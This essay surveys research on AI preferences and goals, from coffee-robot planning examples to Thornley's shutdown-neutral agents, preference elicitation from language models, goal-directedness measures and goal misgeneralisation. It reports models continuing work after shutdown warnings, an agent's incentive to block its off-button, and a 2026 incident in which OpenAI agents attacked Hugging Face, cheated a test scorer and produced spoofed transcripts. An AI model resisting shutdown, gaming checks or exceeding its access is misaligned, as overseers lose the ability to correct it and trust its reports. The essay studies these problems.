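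The all-else-equal goal "the owner has coffee" implies nothing false about the owner's preferences, because it compares only outcomes in which the vase ends up in the same state. It holds whether the owner treasures the vase or would be glad to be rid of it. But the goal doesn't protect the vase, because it doesn't rank two routes that leave the vase in different states. The robot still has to choose one, and a classical planner accepts the first plan it finds that achieves the goal, which may well be the shorter route that breaks the vase.

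A designer who uses a utility function has to add a term for the vase to protect it. The designer does not need to know v exactly, because the longer route is better whenever v is more than about 3.3, a third of the value of the coffee. A designer who uses all-else-equal goals can add "the vase is intact" to the list. The planner can then detect the conflict between the faster route and the safer one, but it needs a priority, a weight or an instruction to ask the owner before it can choose.

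Giving a condition priority protects it less than one might expect, because the order of conditions does not determine how large a risk to it is acceptable. Haddawy and Hanks allow a goal to consist of an ordered series of conditions, in which meeting an earlier condition is better than meeting all the later ones without it. If an intact vase comes first and coffee second, values of 2/3 and 1/3 respect this order. With those values, a robot that knew the outcome of each action would never give up the vase for coffee. If it were uncertain, however, it would fetch the coffee whenever the risk to the vase was below one half.

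These additions all depend on someone thinking of the vase. If the designer also leaves it out of the description of outcomes, the planner cannot detect that the two routes have different residuals.

### Objectives that leave things out

A designer can protect things that nobody has listed by restricting what the robot may change. In 1994, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed adding "don't disturb" conditions to a planner's goals, so that it must achieve each goal without violating them. A condition such as "do not break anything that is intact" would cover the vase, the lamp next to it and whatever the owner buys next week. It provides a default for whatever the goal doesn't mention, which an all-else-equal goal lacks. However, someone still has to choose the conditions, and a strict prohibition doesn't allow trade-offs. If every route carried some small risk of breakage, the robot could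 not fetch coffee.

Omissions from an agent's objective do more harm when the agent can sacrifice what the objective leaves out to get more of what it includes. In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied agents whose objective covers only some of the things a person values, when all of these things compete for limited resources. They proved that, under certain conditions, optimising such an objective eventually makes the person worse off.

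For example, suppose the robot divides ten units of effort between speed and care, and the owner's utility is √speed + √care. With two units on speed and eight on care, her utility is about 4.2. Moving effort from care to speed raises her utility until the two are equal, when it is about 4.5. But a robot whose objective includes only speed will keep going until it puts no effort into care, and her utility will fall to about 3.2. A designer who watched only the early improvement would have no warning of the later loss.

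Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that letting a person revise a robot's objective over time can lead to better results. This works only if the robot lets people interrupt it, and a robot that expects to achieve more by continuing has a reason to stop them from interrupting.

### Preferences between runs of equal length

A theorem of Thornley's concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that anyone will press it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences and plans by predicting its own later choices (Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). If such an agent prefers the outcome of continuing to run to the outcome of shutting down, it will reliably act to prevent shutdown. In a later paper, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes removing this reason to prevent shutdown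 by changing what kind of preferences the agent has.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, point out that this theorem and others like it assume complete preferences. Thornley's proposal drops this assumption. It applies to trajectories, which are whole runs of the agent up to the moment of shutdown, and has two parts:

1. The agent has no preference between any two runs of different lengths.
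2. It has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length.

Suppose a coffee robot can deliver one cup in a short run, or two or three cups in a long run. It prefers three cups to two, but has no preference between the short run and either long run. This lack of preference can't be indifference, because if the robot were indifferent between the short run and each long run, transitivity would make it indifferent between the two long runs. So no single utility function can represent these preferences.

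Cullen and colleagues define an agent's preferences by its choices. The agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. By this definition, adding another cup to a long run does not change how the robot chooses between that run and the short one. If the two runs were tied, even a slight improvement to one would make the robot prefer it.

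The ranking derived from a list of all-else-equal goals is also incomplete, but for another reason. When the goals "coffee" and "the vase is intact" don't determine a ranking of the two routes, the owner may still have a definite preference between them, and the designer can learn it by asking her. Thornley's agent, by contrast, has no hidden preference between a short run and a long one. A designer who confused the two cases might take the missing statement about the vase as evidence that its owner didn't mind which route the robot took.

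Wellman and Doyle assume a complete ranking, but we can still apply their test to Thornley's agent. For an agent that is indifferent to the length of the run, "the run lasts more than an hour" and its negation are both goals in the weak sense. Neither is a goal for Thornley's agent, because it doesn't find either at least as good as the other. Delivering coffee can still be a strict goal if the framing holds the length of the run fixed. Haddawy and Hanks's method would need a separate utility function for each length.

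### Choosing when the length is uncertain

A robot can rarely choose exactly how long it runs, so Thornley also needs a rule for gambles. He proves that the two conditions above, together with others, imply a rule called Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent calculates each option's expected utility for each possible run length. It then adds these utilities without weighting them by the probability of each length, and chooses the option with the higher total.

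Suppose the robot can leave the shutdown button alone or spend some effort on blocking access to it.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Utility if shutdown is early | Utility if shutdown is late | Expected utility | Total over both lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| Block the button | 0.1 | 3 | 9 | 8.4 | 12 |

If the robot maximises expected utility, it blocks the button, because this makes a long and productive run more likely. Under Neutrality+, it leaves the button alone, because blocking it would leave the robot 1 worse off however long the run lasts. As Cullen and colleagues put it, such an agent behaves roughly as you might if you were certain that you could not affect your chance of dying at each moment. Neutrality+ applies only when both options leave the same run lengths possible, so it would not cover blocking the button in a way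 that made early shutdown strictly impossible.

### Training and testing such agents

To train an agent to have these preferences, the researchers make it repeat the same task many times and reduce its reward for choosing the same length again. The reward for collecting a coin of value c on the ith attempt is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here k is the number of available lengths, a is the number of earlier attempts in which the agent chose the same length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The divisor m is the greatest value the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so a perfect short run counts as much as a perfect long one. If there are two lengths and λ is 0.9, repeating the first choice on the second attempt multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. After 31 attempts at one length, choosing it again would multiply the reward by about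 0.2. The agent can't remember its earlier attempts, so it can't alternate. Its best strategy is to choose each length half the time and then perform as well as possible.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested simple agents in a single grid. Cullen and colleagues used 976 small grids for training and 200 for testing. In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or step on a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. An ideal agent presses the button half the time and, whether or not it presses it, always collects the most valuable coin it can reach before shutdown.

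Agents trained with two different learning algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality in grids they had not seen before. Neutrality measures how evenly an agent chooses between lengths, and its maximum is 1 when there are two lengths. The agents also collected about three quarters of the value available at the length they chose. On this measure they did 11% and 18% better than agents with an ordinary reward, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

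*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later paper from the same project, reports tests on two language models with about eight billion parameters each. After training on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, both models chose the best short run and the best long run almost equally often. The researchers then tried 500 prompts of a kind not used in training. Each offered a way to make it more likely that shutdown would come later. As with blocking the button in the example above, this raised the expected score but lowered the score for every possible run length.

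| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The training clearly generalised, but how well depends on how the model picks its answers. Neutrality+ requires the probability of influencing shutdown on these prompts to be zero. A Qwen model that always gave its most probable answer would come close to that, while one that chose answers according to their probabilities would still influence shutdown on about three prompts in ten. The Llama model also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so improved the score for every length, so it seems to have learned a cruder rule than intended. Picking a labelled option in a short prompt is also very different from running errands in a building for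 a day.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that agents of this kind can lose an unlimited amount of value. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields n, an agent that maximises coins always takes the long run, while a neutral agent takes it half the time and collects (n + 1)/2 on average, so its loss grows without limit as n increases. The usefulness scores don't reflect this loss, because they compare the agent only with what was possible at the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness, but reply that an agent that scored well on that measure would have to prefer longer runs and might therefore resist shutdown.

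This drawback seems acceptable when the only way to lengthen a run is to interfere with shutdown, since people who want more coffee can leave the robot switched on. It is less acceptable if ordinary maintenance also lengthens the run. If the designer counts a flat battery as shutdown, the robot has no reason to spend time recharging, but if the designer counts the idle time as part of the run, recharging improves long runs and the robot will do it. The designer therefore has to define shutdown carefully, because here too the description of outcomes affects what the agent does.

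Thorstad also doubts that this sacrifice is necessary. A request to shut down is evidence that something is going wrong, and an agent that cares about human preferences would take it into account. It might also prefer complying with a request to ignoring it, whatever else happened. In one experiment Thorstad discusses, the three most capable of thirteen models kept working after a shutdown warning in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2% or less for two models but only to 72% for the third. In a follow-up on three leading models, explaining exactly how to shut down eliminated the resistance.

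Clear instructions are easier to provide than unusual preferences, so a designer should certainly provide them. But Thorstad's alternative relies on the agent caring enough about people's wishes, and the designer who forgot the vase may have left something out of that concern too. Thornley's proposal is meant to keep the agent from resisting shutdown even when its other preferences are wrong.

Incomplete preferences also carry a risk similar to that of circular preferences. The coffee robot might swap its long run with three cups for the short run, and then swap the short run for the long run with two cups. It has no preference between the two options in either swap, but it ends up with a worse run than it started with. A robot that first settles on a length and then takes the best run of that length avoids this loss, as long as it knows all the options in advance.

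Another worry is that the agent could build other agents that do resist shutdown. In a reply published with *Towards shutdownable agents*, one of the researchers concedes that the proposal alone does not guarantee that this won't happen. The researcher adds that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that the agent would not sacrifice anything to hide that it was building other agents, so people would probably notice.

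### Choosing between the two accounts

For an agent with ordinary, complete preferences, a designer can use Wellman and Doyle's test to check a utility function built by Haddawy and Hanks's method. For each feature the robot might affect, the designer can work out which value the function ranks higher, all else being equal, and ask the owner whether she agrees. The function for coffee and time ranks a broken vase equal to an intact one, and the owner could reject that without giving any numbers. However, somebody would first have to include the vase among the features to check.

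| | All-else-equal goals (Wellman and Doyle) | Goal-structured utility function (Haddawy and Hanks) |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | One judgement for each goal, without numbers, but it has to hold in every circumstance | Two functions for each goal, for degree of success and for timing; at least one function for resources; a weight for each goal and for resources; checks that the goals are independent |
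| Help to plan search | The planner can work backwards from a goal and stop when it finds a plan that achieves it | The planner can work backwards and also reject unfinished plans whose highest possible utility is too low |
| Treatment of conflicts | Leaves conflicting plans unranked until the designer adds priorities or strengths of preference | Uses the weights to resolve every conflict, but can do so wrongly if a trade-off depends on a third goal |
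| Detection of design errors | One case in which the owner prefers the opposite disproves a goal; an omitted goal can show up as unranked plans, if the outcomes record that feature | Inconsistent answers about gambles and implausible trade-offs reveal bad weights; an omitted feature is easy to miss, because every plan still gets a number |

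## Finding out what goals a trained AI system has

A designer who writes a robot's utility function or list of goals can look up what the robot is supposed to pursue, but nobody can do this for a trained neural network. Training adjusts a huge number of internal weights until the network does well on the training examples, and even an explicit reward or instruction doesn't determine what it will pursue in other situations. Researchers therefore have to infer its goals from its behaviour. They can start from preferences, by offering the system choices and working out a ranking, or start from goals, by proposing one and testing how well it explains what the system does.

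### Eliciting preferences from language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) started from preferences. They tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty.

1. They showed the model two descriptions, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B".
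2. They repeated the question, usually ten times, and also swapped the order of the two descriptions.
3. They recorded how often the model chose each description.
4. They fitted a utility to every description, so that differences in utility matched these frequencies as closely as possible.

The fitted model, which researchers call Thurstonian, treats the utility of each description as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

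P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.2 and 0.7 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 69% of the time. If both variances are 2, it chooses x only about 60% of the time.

The 500 descriptions form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers mostly asked about rarely tested pairs with close fitted utilities. They then used the utilities to predict choices left out of the fitting, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. The larger models also rated a gamble closer to the expected utility of its possible results.

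These results show that the answers form a stable ranking, but the ranked items are not outcomes in Wellman and Doyle's sense. "You receive a kayak" is a proposition that leaves almost everything else open, so the model has to fill in the rest, probably with whatever normally accompanies a kayak. To find out whether having a kayak is an all-else-equal goal, researchers would have to compare having one with not having one in many fully described situations.

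The paper's most widely discussed numbers are exchange rates. For each good, such as lives saved in one country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility curve U(N) = a·ln(N) + b, where N is the quantity. By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the difference in their b values divided by a. A model that hardly responds to the number of lives has a small a, so even a slight preference for one country produces a very lopsided rate. The ten-to-one rate may therefore reflect GPT-4o's weak response to the number of lives as much as a preference for saving people in Japan.

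### Rewording and reordering

In their own checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the phrasing and the option labels, and put long, unrelated software logs before each question. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

The order of the options made more difference. Some models kept answering "A" to certain questions even after the researchers swapped the descriptions. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when a model has to pick a letter. GPT-4o, for instance, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns the constant "A" into an even split, and the utilities then predict other choices better.

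This supports the idea that GPT-4o had no preference between $3,000 and the car, but it doesn't show that the two were tied. If they were, GPT-4o should prefer $3,100 to the car. If it instead answered "A" in both orders of that choice, it would have the kind of gap in its preferences that Thornley wants to train into agents. The sums in the example are too far apart to distinguish a tie from a gap.

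Averaging can also hide the fact that a model ignores the options altogether. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports a small test on matters of taste, such as the name of a café, in which a Claude Opus model's choices came out almost perfectly balanced. An indifferent model would produce this result, but so would one that always picks the option in the same position. The paper also reports that translating 18 dilemmas into English changed the preferences elicited from eight models, so whether preferences are stable across languages may depend on the questions.

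*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested whether four small models were less sensitive to order when they reasoned before answering. An estimate of zero means no bias towards either position, and the sign gives the direction of any bias.

| Model | Position bias without reasoning | Position bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.384 | 1.520 |
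| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.305 | −1.141 |

The bias grew in all four, and in Qwen it also changed direction.

A simpler remedy is to let the model decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models two extra options, "equal preference" and "depends". When asked to state their preferences, the models chose one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Forcing a choice may therefore create much of the ranking it appears to reveal. "Depends" can also be the most accurate answer, for example for someone who wants a raincoat only when it rains.

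### Changing the task

People more often ask a model to write something, and leave it to make choices along the way, than ask which state of the world it prefers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same pairs of options, both without a task and as part of four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. They collected more than 1.2 million decisions.

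For 50 of the outcomes, broad categories kept roughly the same order, but the order within categories often changed. The median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47, so a rate of ten to one in one task could easily be four to one or twenty-five to one in another.

In a separate experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of tasks. The difference was significant in 111 of 300 tests, compared with about 15 expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 33 of the 111 significant differences and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had 15, so the more capable model was not more stable here.

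The video script is a weak test of a model's own preferences, because the model writes it in the first person for a user who will read it aloud. A person with stable preferences might also choose differently when writing someone else's lines. This explanation doesn't apply to a news article, however. It also raises a problem for the whole method, because if answers given during a task express a role, answers given without a task may express one too. All five models favoured richer countries more than usual when they had no task, so their answers to the bare question aren't simply an average of their answers during tasks.

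### Choices that do not fit one ranking

A utility function that fits one set of choices should also predict how choices change when an option improves. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with descriptions from Mazeika's set. They wrote seven versions of each description, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. After checking the versions with human reviewers and another language model, they kept 100 of these seven-version sets.

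Each step up a ladder is meant to be an improvement with everything else held fixed, so the method is close to Wellman and Doyle's view of a goal as a direction in which utility never falls. The researchers compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model passed for a given ladder and alternative if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
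|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is strict, since a dip of one choice in 20 is enough to fail it. Seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 times, so even the lowest figure shows a strong tendency to prefer improvements. But the largest model did worse than the middle one in both conditions, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with capability. Reasoning helped all three models, whereas it increased position bias in the four small models.

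*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that these failures are not just noise around a single ranking, which is what the Thurstonian model assumes. Intransitive choices remained when the researchers fixed both the prompt and the order of the options. They also looked at how strongly gpt-oss-20b preferred some options to others in moral dilemmas about who should survive a car accident. If a model usually chooses x over y and y over z, it should choose x over z at least as reliably as it makes either of those choices. The violations of this rule fell into visible blocks. A Thurstonian model can also produce some violations if the utilities of some options vary much more than those of others, but the blocks suggest that the model switches between several rankings.

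If so, there may be no single answer to what the model prefers. A designer could still ask which ranking guides the model in a particular kind of task, but would have to test the model in that task to find out.

### From answers to actions

A model could rank options consistently and never act on the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues looked for a link between a model's rankings and its choices by asking open questions, such as which painting it would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is well above chance when there are many options, but the models were only describing what they would choose.

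*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the elicitation on seven newer models in four subject areas. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every area. So the order in forced-choice answers is real and easy to reproduce. But behavioural experiments using these utilities found a gap between what the models ranked highly and what influenced their behaviour.

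A more direct method is to make the model perform the tasks it chooses. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) did this with twenty models from ten companies. All twenty had similar preferences, and among questions they favoured explaining concepts and troubleshooting. These choices affect the model's next few minutes of work, but they provide little evidence of what it would pursue over a longer period.

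### Scoring a candidate goal

A researcher who starts from goals proposes a goal the system might have and measures how well it explains the system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases such a measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. The mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps.

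1. Choose a candidate utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its level of success.
3. Find which of these behaviours best predicts the mouse. Here it is the one that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.
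4. Compare the average logarithm of the predicted probabilities with the figure for pure guessing.

The prediction scores 0.8·ln(0.8) + 0.2·ln(0.2) = −0.50, and guessing scores ln(0.5) = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always fled from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

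Multiplying the utilities by a constant doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for anything it cannot affect. If nobody knows what goal the system might have, a program can search a whole class of utility functions for the one with the highest score.

They tried this in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, the agent's score for that goal fell, because more kinds of behaviour would now succeed. The search still found a high score for a utility function that rewarded only the nearest goal squares, which were the ones the agent went to. The agent's behaviour was optimal for the larger goal, so the highest-scoring candidate can be narrower than the goal that produced the behaviour.

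Means and ends are also hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect a final result only through an intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for that state as for the final result. So an agent that wants money next week, and can get it only by finishing a job tomorrow, looks at least as directed towards finishing the job as towards getting the money.

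The result depends on which variables the researcher includes. A mouse heading for warmth may score low for cheese, but that would not show that it has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides. The method also requires running other behaviours in the same environment, which is easy in a grid and much harder for a language model working on the open internet.

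### Whether language models use what they can do

A low score could also mean that the agent is incompetent. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might do all it can to find the cheese and still miss it half the time. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove this ambiguity by comparing an agent with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

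goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm with one reading and 0.4 cm with the average of four.

To find the model's full ability, the researchers asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of this size and stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 cm and the simulated agent's average 17 cm. A model whose towers average 16 cm, halfway between the two, has a goal-directedness of 0.5.

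Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. The tasks included dividing blocks into two towers of similar height and building such towers while random errors and irrelevant text interrupted the model. Another task combined all the others. Each model attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

- No model appeared fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.
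- Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, and then went ahead with one reading each.
- The models came out in roughly the same order across tasks. The order was also similar on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell.
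- Urging a model to try hard improved its results, but not to the level its abilities would allow.

According to a separate check, the longer conversation didn't account for the drop in measuring. But a model may fall short because it has other aims. Developers often train models to finish promptly and answer briefly, and a model that stops after one measurement may be serving those aims well. On the all-else-equal account, building the tallest tower could still be a strict goal for it. The test measures how far a model will go for the goal in its instructions, and Everitt and colleagues state that it isn't meant to detect other goals.

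*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) repeats the warning that failure may reflect limited ability, and argues for examining a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. The researchers changed an agent's environment in ways that should not matter to its goal. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but cues that merely looked like goals affected its behaviour. The researchers then trained simple programs, called probes, to read information about the goal from the agent's internal activity before and after it reasoned. Finding such information shows that the agent represents something about its goal, but showing that the goal guides its actions would also require altering that information and checking whether the behaviour changes.

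### Any behaviour maximises something

Both methods rely on how well a utility function fits. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that a fit sometimes provides no evidence of a goal. He was responding to a common argument that advanced AI systems will avoid choices that lose them money for nothing, so their behaviour will maximise some utility function, and they will therefore pursue goals.

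Shah objected to the last step. Take a robot that does nothing but spin on the spot, and let an outcome be a whole history, including everything the robot does. Define the utility of a history h as follows:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one this robot would take at that point, and 0 otherwise.

A robot that spins gets the highest possible utility under a utility function that rewards spinning. We can write a similar function for a robot that delivers parcels, one that breaks vases, or one that follows a fixed list of random movements. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* states that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. Because any behaviour maximises some utility function, we can't use this property to distinguish systems that pursue goals from systems that don't.

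This seems clearly true of utility functions over unrestricted histories. The function for the spinning robot contains only the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so nobody could use it to predict what the robot would do if someone blocked its way.

The usual reply is to restrict the utility function. If it may depend only on where parcels end up, most behaviour doesn't maximise it, so a robot that does is doing something unusual. MacDermott and colleagues do this by leaving the system's own actions out of the variables they score. They warn that otherwise every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. They also mention that one could instead penalise complicated utility functions. They describe a 2018 method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues for calculating the probability that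 a system is an agent pursuing some utility function and the probability that it is "just a device".

The simplest form of the objection also doesn't apply to Mazeika's fits. Each description must have the same utility in every comparison, so a model that answered at random, or preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, would fit badly. A good fit is therefore evidence about the model's answers, but it doesn't show that the model steers events towards the descriptions it ranks highly. The gap between fitted utilities and behaviour is a reason to doubt that it does.

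Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes Shah's conclusion in another way. She defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence still creates pressure towards it. This might work for a robot that already cares about parcels and battery power. If it wastes power by switching among three routes in a circle, ending the cycle will make it better at delivering parcels. The argument is weaker for a robot that only spins, because it has nothing to improve. In either case, knowing about this pressure would help us predict what future systems will be like, but we would still need another method to find a particular system's goals.

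This problem is closely related to the dependence of goals on framings, although neither Shah nor Wellman and Doyle compare the two. As the raincoat example showed, one can find a goal in almost any ranking given enough freedom in describing outcomes, and one can also fit any behaviour given enough freedom in choosing a utility function.

A new framing changes which outcomes we compare without changing the agent's ranking. Shah's construction invents a new ranking to fit the same behaviour. The framing problem therefore remains even if we know the agent's preferences perfectly, while Shah's problem arises because we don't. Choosing the description of outcomes before looking for a goal, for reasons that don't depend on the answer, helps with both problems. A reasonable start is to restrict the description to things that the agent can affect but that are separate from its own movements.

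### The coin at the end of the level

Even with a sensible description of outcomes, we can't tell which goal a system has if the evidence fits every candidate goal equally well. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ended the level and gave a reward of 10, which was the only reward in the game.

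In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. We can therefore describe what happened using two attributes, one for each goal the agent might have learned.

| | Reaches the end of the level | Does not reach the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the coin | Happened in training | Never happened |
| Does not get the coin | Never happened | Happened in training |

An all-else-equal test of "gets the coin" needs two outcomes that differ only in whether the agent gets the coin. Training provided no such pair, and none for "reaches the end" either, because in the training levels the agent got the coin exactly when it reached the end. Utility functions for the two goals would therefore have predicted the same behaviour, and MacDermott's measure would have given them equal scores.

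The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal didn't. It happened less often when they randomly placed the coin in more of the training levels.

The test shows that the agent had not reliably learned to seek the coin. It is less clear whether its goal was to reach the end of the level, since it might only have learned to keep moving right while avoiding danger. One could distinguish between these by starting the agent on the right and putting the end of the level on the left.

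Later work found that modest changes to training can be enough for an agent to learn to find the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, confirmed the original result, then trained an agent on levels with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20%. This agent found coins anywhere in the level, even though it had never seen one near the start. It had seen coins away from the wall during training, and those cases distinguished getting the coin from reaching the wall.

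Such cases are easy to add once somebody has thought of both goals. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method for when the designer notices the ambiguity too late. Its agent, ACE, trained on the usual levels with the coin at the end, then continued learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward information there. The paper says that ACE correctly learned to pursue the coin. The new levels can show that the coin isn't always at the end, but without rewards they can't show whether the designer meant the goal to be the coin or the end of the level. A method like this therefore needs some further reason to favour the coin, and that reason might not apply in another game.

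### What OpenAI's agents were after

Investigators usually can't rerun a real incident under changed conditions to see which goal an AI system was pursuing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in August that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was not their main purpose.

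METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, jointly examined what the agents did, the reasoning they wrote down, and the messages they sent one another. Greenblatt (2026), who took part, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. This timing helps to distinguish between the candidate goals, because agents that only needed a way to produce answers would have had little reason to continue once they had found the cheat.

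The written evidence is more direct but easier to doubt. A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its behaviour. Some of the records were also false. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, noze's summary of the report, puts the share of spoofed transcripts at 7% of those examined. The judgement is therefore strongest where actions, reasoning and messages all support the same conclusion.

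Understanding the scorer was probably also a means to a high score. Agents that valued the score for itself would have acted much like agents that valued it only because training had rewarded it. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to watch similar agents when a high score brings no reward, or when the agents can see that nobody is keeping score.
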